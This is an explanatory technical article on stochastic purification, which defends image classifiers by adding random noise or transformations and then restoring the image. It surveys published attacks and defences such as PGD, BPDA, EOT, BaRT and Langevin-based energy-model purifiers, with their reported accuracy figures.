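# Stochastic purification: defending image classifiers by adding random noise and removing it

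## Adversarial images and the idea of random purification

Stochastic purification defends image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories, against pictures altered on purpose to cause a mistake. Before the classifier labels an image, a purifier changes the image at random, most often by adding noise, and then restores a clean-looking picture. An attacker's alteration is usually faint, so the noise may mask it while the object in the picture stays recognizable. The purifier draws new random numbers each time, so the same input yields a different cleaned picture on each run.

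### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started with photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and used numerical optimisation to search for very small changes that would produce a different label. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals, but AlexNet labelled every one shown in the paper as an ostrich. Many adversarial examples made for one network also fooled others with different settings or training data. Later networks share the weakness, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

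Such changes are very different from ordinary noise. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described them as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Szegedy and colleagues tested both kinds of change on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. When the digits had crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, it got none right.

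Tests of a defence limit how much the attacker can change an image, since the attacker could otherwise replace it with a picture of something else. This limit is called the perturbation budget. An ℓ∞ budget caps the change to any single pixel value. An ℓ2 budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which many papers write as 0.031, therefore lets the attacker change every red, green and blue value by up to 8 on the original scale.

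Most of the experiments use two datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. ImageNet, in its usual form, has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, set the now-customary budgets of 8/255 (ℓ∞) or 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet.

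Results under the two CIFAR-10 budgets are not comparable. Each image has 3,072 values, and shifting them all by 8/255 gives a change of ℓ2 length 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows less than a third of that length. The attacker can spread it evenly, at about 2.3/255 per value, or concentrate it on a few pixels.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated from a small study that even humans score only about 90% on CIFAR-10 images attacked with a budget of 8/255, because some of the images no longer fit their original label. Classifiers therefore shouldn't be expected to score perfectly at this budget.

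### Measuring robustness

Standard accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the defended classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is ideally the share it gets right under every change within the budget, but Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is intractable in general. Researchers instead run a particular attack and count the images the classifier still gets right. The result is an upper estimate, since a better attack may succeed where the first one failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to break a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can work.

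Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true accuracy under attack. It counts only the images for which a mathematical proof guarantees that no change within a stated radius alters the answer, so no future attack within that radius can reduce it. Noisy defences usually get this guarantee from randomised smoothing, which takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of an image. The bound is often pessimistic, and a classifier may be much more robust than anyone can prove.

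An attack on a defended classifier normally assumes the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the network, its weights and the defence. An adaptive attack makes full use of that knowledge and targets the particular defence. The standard building block is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats the step

x ← Π( x + s · sign(∇L) )

where L is the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the correct label becomes less likely. The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. PGD moves every value by a small amount s in the harmful direction, and Π then pulls back any value that has left the budget. In their CIFAR-10 tests Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used up to 20 steps of 2/255 from a random starting point, so that the attack could reach the edge of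 an 8/255 budget in a few steps and spend the rest searching along it. "PGD-20" in a results table means twenty such steps.

PGD can fail for simple reasons, such as a badly chosen step size. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the first PGD version left accuracy at 89.48% and the second reduced it to zero, which supports running both. AutoAttack found lower accuracy under attack than previously published for all but one of 49 models without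 random parts, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. It remains the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

### Retraining the classifier or cleaning its input

The defence against which purification has to compete is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues formulated it as a problem with two nested parts:

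minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and δ for any change within the budget. In practice, the inner maximum is a PGD attack on each training image, and the outer part is ordinary training on the attacked images. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% standard accuracy with normal training. With adversarial training at 8/255, its standard accuracy was 87.3% and its accuracy under PGD-20 was 45.8%. The gain has held up well. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a model from the same group, its robust accuracy fell only from the published 47.04% to 44.04%.

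Nine years of work have raised these numbers, though not to the level of undefended classifiers. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the adversarially trained models on RobustBench with the best ordinary classifiers:

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean standard accuracy | Mean robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Best ordinary classifier, standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 99.50% |
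| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 99.50% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 91.00% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has 93.6% standard and 75.28% robust accuracy. On average, robust models at this setting lose 12.01 points of standard accuracy relative to ordinary classifiers, but part of this gap comes from differences in network design, and the loss is 7.59 points when the designs match. Training also takes more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much as a normal one, and their best model needed 300 million synthetic images.

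Purification leaves the classifier unchanged: if f is the classifier and g the purifier, the defended system computes f(g(x)) for an input image x. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) explain that a purifier trained without reference to any attack or classifier can be placed in front of an existing system. It may also help against kinds of change that nobody anticipated, whereas most adversarial training protects only against the attack used in training. Purification shifts the extra computation from training to use, because every image has to pass through the purifier. Nie and colleagues also report that earlier purifiers usually performed worse than adversarial training, particularly under adaptive attacks.

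Attacking f(g(x)) by PGD requires a gradient through g, but many purifiers do not supply a usable one. Some include operations such as rounding, which have no helpful gradient, and others chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner addressed this with the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the real purifier forwards but substitutes a simpler function when computing the gradient. Since a purified image closely resembles its input, the simplest choice is to treat g as if it changed nothing and use the gradient of f at the purified image. This makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but it often works. They used BPDA and related techniques to examine nine defences from a single 2018 conference. Seven owed their apparent strength to unusable gradients, and the attacks defeated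 six of these completely and one partially.

BPDA only approximates the true gradient, so a defence may survive it just because the approximation is poor. For purifiers built on diffusion models, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) recommends computing the gradient through the whole purifier wherever memory allows.

### Why designers wanted randomness

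A purifier without randomness, joined to a classifier, is a longer classifier. The attacker can compute the exact cleaned image and its label, adjust the input and try again. With a random purifier, the attacker knows the procedure and the distribution of the random numbers, but not the numbers that the defender will draw. The attacker therefore has to choose one image without knowing which cleaned version the classifier will receive.

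Early findings made random purification look promising. Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits, which suggests that a small random change might move an adversarial image out of its pocket. Adversarial images made by standard methods also often stopped working after minor changes of angle or lighting. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) set out to remove this weakness in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*.

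Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), handles randomness by raising the average loss over all random draws t instead of the loss for a single draw. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker can sample several draws, compute a gradient for each and take the mean. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures with random rotation, rescaling, noise and shifts, the classifier gave the resulting images the attacker's chosen label in 96.4% of draws on average. The group also 3D-printed a turtle whose surface pattern made a classifier label it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. In results tables, "PGD+EOT" means PGD with averaged gradients, often over 20 draws per step.

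Randomness can still be useful against EOT. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image, and a wide enough range could push that change beyond the budget. A defence with this property leaves fewer adversarial examples within reach. Randomness can also make gradient estimates so noisy that an attack misses existing adversarial examples, and measured robust accuracy does not distinguish between the two effects. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, concluded that noisy gradients are often the main source of a random defence's apparent strength.

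RobustBench excluded randomised classifiers partly for this reason. These classifiers may also label the same image differently on different runs, so robust accuracy needs a different definition, typically an average over runs. When Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to random defences by averaging 20 gradients, all nine published figures they checked fell, seven by more than ten points.

### The score and the diffusion model

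A purifier needs information about what clean images look like. One form of this information is the score, ∇ log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density of images. The score is a vector with one component per pixel value, and it points in the direction in which the density increases fastest. If an attack has made an image slightly less natural, small steps along the score should tend to undo the damage.

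Diffusion models, the image generators behind many later purifiers, learn the score at many levels of noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, start from a clean image x and produce a noisy one by

x_t = √α·x + √(1−α)·ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every pixel value. The number α depends on the step t and falls from almost 1 to almost 0. In their version there are 1,000 steps. Each has a small noise share β_t, which rises from 0.0001 to 0.02, and α is the product of the factors 1−β up to step t. The formula jumps straight to any noise level without passing through the earlier ones.

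Training consists of picking an image, a step and a noise sample at random, showing the network x_t and t, and penalising the squared error of its guess ε̂ at the noise. The best possible guess is the average of all the noise samples that could have led to x_t. *An explicit formulation of the learned noise predictor* (2025) derives from this why the guess also yields the score of the noisy images, which equals −ε̂/√(1−α). One learned step back towards a clean image is then

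x_{t−1} = ( x_t − β_t·ε̂/√(1−α) ) / √(1−β_t) + σ_t·z

Each step subtracts a little of the estimated noise, and the last term adds fresh noise z, of size σ_t, at every step except the final one. The fresh noise is usually larger than the part subtracted, but the total still falls from step to step because the fresh noise points in a random direction, while the subtraction works directly against the noise already in the image. The model generates a picture by starting from pure noise and taking all 1,000 steps. The DiffPure method of Nie and colleagues purifies an attacked image by adding a moderate amount of noise and taking only the steps that remain from that noise level.

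In this formula, α is about 0.90 at step 100, so the image shrinks to 95% of its strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Ho and colleagues scale pixel values to run from −1 to 1, twice the usual range, so an attack budget of 8/255 becomes 0.063. The noise added to each pixel value is therefore typically about five times as large as the biggest change the attacker can make.

The attack as a whole is harder to hide with noise. If it uses the full budget at all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, its total length after shrinking is about 3.3, while the noise along the attack's direction has a standard deviation of only 0.32. A network sensitive to that pattern could still detect it. How much of the pattern survives depends on the denoiser and can't be determined from the formula alone.

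## Random resizing, cropping and other image transformations

The earliest random purifiers used ordinary image processing, such as rescaling and cropping, with settings chosen at random for every input. They had no learned model of natural images. Two research groups proposed defences of this kind for ImageNet classifiers in November 2017, and both reported high accuracy under attack.

### Random resizing and padding

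Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, purify an image in two random steps before passing it to an existing network, which needs no retraining. The first step rescales a 299-by-299-pixel image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels per side. The second places the result at a random position on a 331-by-331 canvas and fills the rest with zeros. An image with sides of r pixels fits on the canvas in (332 − r)² positions, which gives 12,528 patterns across all 32 sizes. On 5,000 images that all four test networks originally classified correctly, the networks still classified 97.3% to 99.3% correctly after random resizing and padding.

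The group tried three attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the whole budget in a single step along the sign of the gradient. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier by a linear one to find the smallest change that flips the label. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses numerical optimisation to search for a change with small ℓ2 length. The attacker either knew nothing of the defence, or prepared the image against one fixed pattern or against 21 at once (five sizes in up to five positions each). The defender always drew new patterns. The table shows the resulting accuracy for Inception-v3 and, in the last column, for a different network with adversarial training.

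| Attack | Defence unknown | One pattern | 21 patterns | 21 patterns, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% | 87.9% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 93.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% | 86.1% |

Without the defence, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 0%, so the improvement looked very large. A follow-up experiment suggests that those two attacks were fragile. The group prepared images against three placements that differed by one pixel and tested them on a fourth. Accuracy was 97.2% against DeepFool and 70.2% against Carlini-Wagner. DeepFool stops once the label flips, so the image is barely across the decision boundary and a slight shift can easily bring it back. FGSM always uses the largest perturbation allowed, and its images still fooled the model after resizing much more often.

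The table also shows that accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack fell by more than a third when the attacker considered 21 patterns instead of one, and nothing suggested that more patterns wouldn't lower it further. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that the strongest attacker would consider all 12,528 patterns, but they called this "computationally impossible" and added that such an attack might not converge.

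The method, combined with an adversarially trained network, came second among 107 entries in a 2017 defence competition, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) also reports. The combination scored 0.924 over 156 attacks, against 0.773 for the same kind of adversarial training alone. For the competition, the group also averaged predictions over 30 random patterns per image.

### Rebuilding images from random pixels and patches

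Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, went further and rebuilt the picture. One of their purifiers drops each pixel with probability one half and then looks for the smoothest image that agrees with the remaining pixels. If x is the input and M is a random mask with a 1 for every pixel that stays, the purifier solves

minimise over z of ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

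The first term keeps the new image z close to x at the surviving pixels. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises fine-grained patterns like those attacks usually add. The group set λ to 0.03.

Their other main purifier, image quilting, covers the picture with overlapping patches of 5 by 5 pixels and replaces each with a similar patch from a database of a million patches of clean photographs. It picks at random among the ten closest matches and cuts the overlaps so that the seams are hard to see. The classifier receives none of the pixels that the attacker altered, but the attacker can still influence which patches the purifier chooses. As a simpler alternative, the group averaged predictions over 30 random crops of each image.

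They measured attack size as the ℓ2 length of the change divided by that of the image, and mostly used an average of 0.06. In their harder setting, the attacker knew the network and its weights but not that images passed through a purifier first. With networks trained on transformed images, accuracy across four attacks was 41% to 50% with cropping, 31% to 48% with total-variation reconstruction, and 31% to 40% with quilting. Standard accuracy was between 65% and 70%. A network adversarially trained against FGSM scored 69% on FGSM images but 1.84% under DeepFool. When the attacker prepared the images on a separate, ordinary network, accuracy with all three purifiers combined was about 71%.

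Guo and colleagues concluded that randomness was "particularly crucial". They also considered it an advantage that neither reconstruction nor quilting has a convenient gradient. However, none of their attacks included the purifier.

### Stochastic gradients as false security

Neither group had tested an attack that drew new random numbers as it ran. Athalye and colleagues did so in 2018 and used the term "stochastic gradients" for the weakness it exposed. In a random defence, the gradient depends on the draw, and a gradient from one draw can point in a direction that is useless for most others. An attack that relies on a single draw can therefore fail, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

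Against random resizing, they used expectation over transformation (EOT) with fresh draws at every step, so they did not need to go through all 12,528 patterns. The attack reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 0.0% with a smaller budget of 0.031, whereas the lowest accuracy Xie and colleagues had reported was 32.8%. It also produced the attacker's chosen label for every image, even when success required the classifier to be wrong in all ten runs. They attributed the earlier attack's weaker results to overfitting to its 21 fixed patterns.

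Athalye and colleagues also broke the purifiers of Guo and colleagues. They used EOT alone against random cropping, and combined it with the simplest form of BPDA against total-variation reconstruction and quilting. The strongest of these defences had 0% accuracy at the smallest perturbation size that its designers had considered. A third defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off units inside the network. Its designers had tested it only against single-step attacks. An attack that averaged ten gradients per step reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

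Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that even the averaging was mostly unnecessary. They repeated these attacks with a single random draw per step. The attack on random resizing succeeded in every case after 200 gradient computations, where the original had used 30,000. The attack on the defence of Guo and colleagues succeeded in 99.0% of cases after 1,000. A standard attack takes many small steps, each with a new draw, so it already averages over the randomness. Averaging within each step did help against stronger noise. They tested ImageNet classifiers under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the full pixel range. With 1,000 gradient computations in total, using ten draws per step instead of one raised the success rate of a targeted attack (one that aims at a particular wrong label) from 34.8% to 40.3%.

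### The Barrage of Random Transforms

If the first defences had too little randomness, an obvious remedy was to add more. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combined many individually weak transformations into one defence, BaRT. According to NVIDIA's article *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, the purifier has 25 transformations, including noise, reduced colour precision and changes to the image's frequencies, and applies up to ten of them to each image in random order and with random strengths. Its designers could defeat each transformation when it was used alone.

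On ImageNet, BaRT with ten transformations had a standard accuracy of 65%, compared with 76% for the same type of network without it. Under an attack that used BPDA and EOT with 40 draws, its accuracy was 36%. Targeted attacks never succeeded. The paper's headline claim of a 24-fold improvement is relative to an adversarially trained network with 1.5% accuracy, a very weak baseline.

The designers also compared the gradients at successive steps of the attack. With ten transformations these were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.016, where 1 would mean the same direction. They took this as evidence that no single change could defeat so many combinations. NVIDIA counted the computing time an attacker would need as a further advantage, since running all the attacks had taken almost a year on one of its DGX machines. Athalye and colleagues had already rejected this kind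 of argument, saying that a defence isn't more robust than another that withstands the same attacks just because it takes longer to break.

The gradients may also have been unrelated because the attack computed them badly. Some of BaRT's transformations have no usable gradient, so Raff and colleagues had trained a small network to imitate each transformation and differentiated the imitation instead. In a long chain of transformations, one bad imitation can make the whole gradient inaccurate. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that these imitations were poor. Each output pixel of the imitating network could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network could not copy a crop that moves pixels much further. The networks had also been trained on unaltered images, but during an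 attack they receive images that other transformations have already changed.

They rebuilt BaRT, whose code and weights were not public, and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Standard accuracy was 88.10%, and it fell to 52.32% under the original type of attack. An attack that treated every transformation as if it changed nothing reduced accuracy to 36.49%. Using exact gradients where they existed and the imitations elsewhere reduced it to 25.24%.

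Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this type, in case BaRT's designers had chosen poor settings. They used 33 transformations, all with usable gradients, and searched automatically for the probability and strength of each that gave the highest robust accuracy. Under the usual EOT attack, this defence had a robust accuracy of 70.79% on Imagenette, so it seemed much better than BaRT.

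Their own attack reduced the noise in the gradient estimates. Whereas EOT averages the losses of separate draws, the new attack first averages the network's raw class scores over the draws, then maximises the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct one. It also gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections, which are shortcuts around blocks of layers, and steps along several running averages of past gradients, which smooths out random variation between steps. Robust accuracy fell to 6.34%. The running averages mattered most. Robust accuracy was 23% when they were the only change, and 51% with the other changes but without them.

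The same defence scored 85.46% under AutoAttack. One reason for the high score is that AutoAttack usually stops working on an image after the first misclassification. With a random classifier, that misclassification may result from one unlucky draw, and the next run may classify the image correctly. A high AutoAttack score is therefore weak evidence that a random purifier is robust.

The comparison with adversarial training was also unfavourable. Sitawarin and colleagues used budgets of 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

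| Defence | Imagenette, standard | Imagenette, robust | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.41% | 0.00% | 95.10% | 0.00% |
| Tuned random transformations | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |
| Adversarial training alone (Mądry and colleagues' method) | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |

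On CIFAR-10, the random transformations gave some protection, but adversarial training alone gave more at about the same standard accuracy. Adding the transformations to adversarial training made the result worse. The group suspected that the attack they used in training was too weak, since it took 50 steps and their full attack needed more than a thousand before its success rate levelled off.

### The trade-off between robustness and invariance

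Gao and colleagues looked for a reason why these defences keep failing, beyond mistakes in particular tests. A classifier F is invariant to a random transformation t if F(t(x)) = F(x) for every input x and every random draw. The transformation then never changes the answer, so an attack that works on the bare classifier also works on the defended one. But designers want invariance, because without it the transformation also causes errors on ordinary images. They usually get it by training the classifier on transformed images, which also removes the source of the protection.

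They illustrated this with a toy problem in which each input is a single number x. Inputs labeled +1 follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and inputs labeled −1 follow one with mean −1. The best classifier returns the sign of x. The attacker may move x by up to ε. The purifier adds normal noise with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The mean of the noise represents how transformations shift images away from the classifier's training data.

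Gao and colleagues counted how many of the originally correct answers stay correct under attack. If Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u, the undefended classifier keeps a share of

Φ(1 − ε) / Φ(1)

With the noise, and no retraining, the share becomes

( Φ′(−ε) + Φ′(2 − ε) ) / ( Φ′(0) + Φ′(2) )

where Φ′(u) = Φ( u/√(1+σ²) ) accounts for the wider spread. Retraining moves the decision boundary by 1 to cancel the shift, and the share is then Φ′(1 − ε) / Φ′(1). A majority vote over many draws removes the remaining randomness and leaves the sign of x again, exactly as if there were no purifier. For ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, the formulas give these values:

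| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of these that survive the attack | Correct under attack, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise and retraining | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retraining and majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The third column shows that protection is greatest when the classifier copes worst with the noise, and disappears as the classifier becomes invariant to the noise again. Gao and colleagues proved that in this setting more invariance always means less protection. The last column shows that, over all inputs, adding noise never beats having no defence, because the classifier loses more correct answers to the noise than the noise protects from the attacker.

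They then tested the argument on Imagenette with an attack budget of 8/255, taking a majority vote over 500 predictions for each image. For BaRT with up to six transformations, training the network on transformed images raised its standard accuracy above 90%, but it also raised the attacks' success rate to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise instead of the transformations, targeted attacks almost never worked on a network that hadn't been trained on noisy images, once the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.3. Training made the attacks much more effective, though it removed less of the protection than it did for BaRT. These success rates exclude images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, so the low rates before training partly reflect a network that was already making many mistakes.

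The argument fits the earlier results. Ordinary networks kept more than 97% of their correct answers under random resizing, so they were already close to invariant to it and it could do little to protect them. Training on transformed images greatly improved the results of Guo and colleagues, which seems to contradict the argument. But their attacker ignored the purifier, and the largest gains came on adversarial images made against a different network. Retraining helped the classifier recognize purified images, and no attack was adapted to that change.

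Random transformations can still hinder an attacker who knows little about them and can query the classifier only a few times. But Gao and colleagues note that even this attacker may be able to work out the transformations and average over them on a copy of the classifier.

Randomised smoothing, a later method, also trains classifiers on noisy images, and the experiment with Gaussian noise shows that this training weakens whatever protection the noise gave against actual attacks. The certificates from randomised smoothing are unaffected, because they depend on how stable the majority answer is, not on confusing an attacker. Gao and colleagues also included the diffusion-based purifier DiffPure in the class their argument covers, but considered it too complex and computationally demanding for them to reach a firm conclusion about it.

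The argument does not rule out a purifier that protects the classifier without lowering its accuracy. Full invariance means giving the same answer before and after purification for every input, including adversarial ones. A purifier that preserved the labels of clean images and restored those of attacked images would not be invariant in this sense. Gao and colleagues recommended looking for defences whose variation affects only adversarial inputs. The evidence so far is not encouraging. *FlowPure* (2025), which introduced a purifier based on another type of generative model, found that extra randomness improved robustness to adaptive attacks but lowered standard accuracy, and linked this to the same trade-off. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) held the noise fixed to examine a separate question, how much of a diffusion purifier's strength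 comes from randomness.

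## Langevin sampling with energy and score models

In late 2017, researchers also began building purifiers on generative models, which learn from clean images what real pictures look like. The first versions searched for a more probable image close to the input, and later ones drew such an image at random.

### Searching for a more probable image

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, trained a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each colour value of an image from the values before it. Multiplying the predictions gives a probability for the whole image. Attacked CIFAR-10 images had systematically lower probabilities than clean ones, although the PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier. The purifier tries to undo this by solving

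maximise p(z), with every value of z within 16 of the input (on the scale from 0 to 255)

PixelDefend cannot find an exact solution, so it goes through the image once, row by row, and replaces each value with the most probable one in the allowed range. With the purifier, an ordinary network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest of five attacks at a budget of 8/255, compared with 0% without it. A network that had also trained on FGSM images kept 70%. These attacks targeted the classifier alone. When the group tried to attack the purifier and classifier together, the gradient vanished over the long computation. Ten hours of computing produced 100 images, none of which fooled the defence.

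*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) purifies images with a generative adversarial network, whose generator G turns a short vector v of random numbers into an image. It searches for the v that minimises ‖G(v) − x‖², where x is the input image, and gives the classifier G(v) instead of x. The search takes 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points. On MNIST, with four classifiers and three attacks in which the attacker had full knowledge of the defence, accuracy was between 91.6% and 98.9%, compared with at most 33.1% without the defence.

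Neither result held up. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%, and found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no extra robustness. For Defense-GAN, they showed that adversarial images exist among the generator's own outputs, so an image can be probable under a generative model and still be misclassified. These images need a change only 1.46 times as large as on an undefended classifier. A perfect search would return such an image unaltered, but the actual search was inaccurate enough to change it, which made the attack fail. BPDA then reduced accuracy to 55%. Part of Defense-GAN's remaining robustness therefore came from errors in its search.

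### The Langevin update

Langevin dynamics replaces the search for one best image with a random walk that prefers probable images. Each step is

x_{k+1} = x_k + (τ²/2) · ∇ log p(x_k) + τ · z_k

where τ sets the step size and z_k is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The middle term moves the image along the score, towards higher probability, and the last term shakes it. If the steps are small and there are enough of them, the walk visits images about as often as their probability p warrants, wherever it started.

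A one-dimensional example shows what this does to a small perturbation. Suppose an "image" is a single number, and the density has two equal peaks with standard deviation 1, one at −4 for cats and one at 4 for dogs. A clean dog is at 4.5, and an attacker has moved it to 5.0. Near the dog peak the score is 4 − x. With τ² = 0.2, so that τ is about 0.447, one step from the attacked position gives

5.0 + 0.1 · (4 − 5.0) + 0.447 · z = 4.9 + 0.447 · z

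If z happens to be −0.8, the result is 4.54. The same draw takes the clean dog from 4.5 to 4.09, so the gap between the two has shrunk from 0.50 to 0.45. Every further step multiplies the gap by 0.9, while the noise spreads out the positions that either starting point can lead to:

| Steps | Gap between the average positions | Standard deviation of the positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
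| 10 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 1.03 |

After 30 steps, it is practically impossible to tell from the final position whether the walk began at 4.5 or at 5.0, and the chance that it has crossed to the cat peak is still well below 1%. Over a million steps, however, it would cross many times and lose all trace of the original class. A purifier therefore has to run long enough to remove the effect of the attack but stop before the image is likely to change class.

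### Long chains from an energy-based model

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, built a purifier on this principle. Their generative model is energy-based, which means that it defines the probability of an image as

p(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z

A small neural network computes the energy U, which should be low for natural images. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z for images, but Langevin sampling works without it because the score, −∇U(x), does not depend on Z.

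Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images that the model produces by Langevin sampling. Earlier models usually produced realistic images after about a hundred steps but oversaturated ones after thousands, which an ordinary classifier cannot label. Hill and colleagues corrected this by training in two phases, first with Adam, a fast optimiser, and then with plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate. The second phase gradually made the long-run images resemble the short-run ones. A model trained with Adam throughout was useless as a long-chain purifier because standard accuracy dropped too far.

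The purifier takes 1,500 steps with τ = 0.01, on pixel values from 0 to 1. The noise in a single step is about a third of the 8/255 budget. Without the score term, the noise from all 1,500 steps would add up to a standard deviation of 0.39, about twelve times the budget. Chains of up to 100 steps gave almost no robustness. With longer chains, robustness increased gradually and levelled off at around 2,000 steps. The group chose 1,500 steps as a compromise between robustness, standard accuracy and computing time. *Stochastic Security as a Performance Metric for Quantum-enhanced Generative AI* (2023) later found that training the energy model with longer chains also improves purification.

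On CIFAR-10, the purifier reduced the standard accuracy of an ordinary classifier from 95.30% to 84.12%. At a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 78.91% when the attacker ignored the purifier and 54.90% under BPDA combined with EOT. The 54.90% is higher than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training, but the best adversarially trained network in the comparison reached 62.5%. Two earlier energy-based defences scored only 36.7% and 12.6% with the usual ten steps, even when the attacker ignored their purifiers, and longer chains helped them little.

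### Averaging over chains and the argument from chaos

A single chain may turn a borderline image into one that the classifier gets wrong, even if most chains would give the right answer. Hill and colleagues therefore defined the defended classifier as an average,

F(x) = average of f(T(x)) over all random chains

where T(x) is the result of one chain and f gives the classifier's raw class scores. They approximated F with 150 chains per image. With about ten chains, many images changed their label from one run to the next, whereas 150 gave consistent answers.

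The defence includes averaging because an attacker who can try repeatedly would otherwise eventually succeed by luck. Averaging also makes the test fairer, because F has no randomness left. An image either fools it or doesn't, and EOT is the natural way to estimate its gradient. In the tests, the attacker used 15 chains for each gradient, up to 50 steps and five restarts. Whenever the 15 chains gave a wrong label, the researchers ran 150 chains before counting the attack as successful.

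In the toy problem of Gao and colleagues, a majority vote cancelled the effect of the noise, so the defended classifier made the same predictions as the undefended one. Langevin sampling can do better because the score pulls a clean image and its attacked version towards the same peak of the learned density. This changes the average prediction, so some protection can remain after voting removes the randomness.

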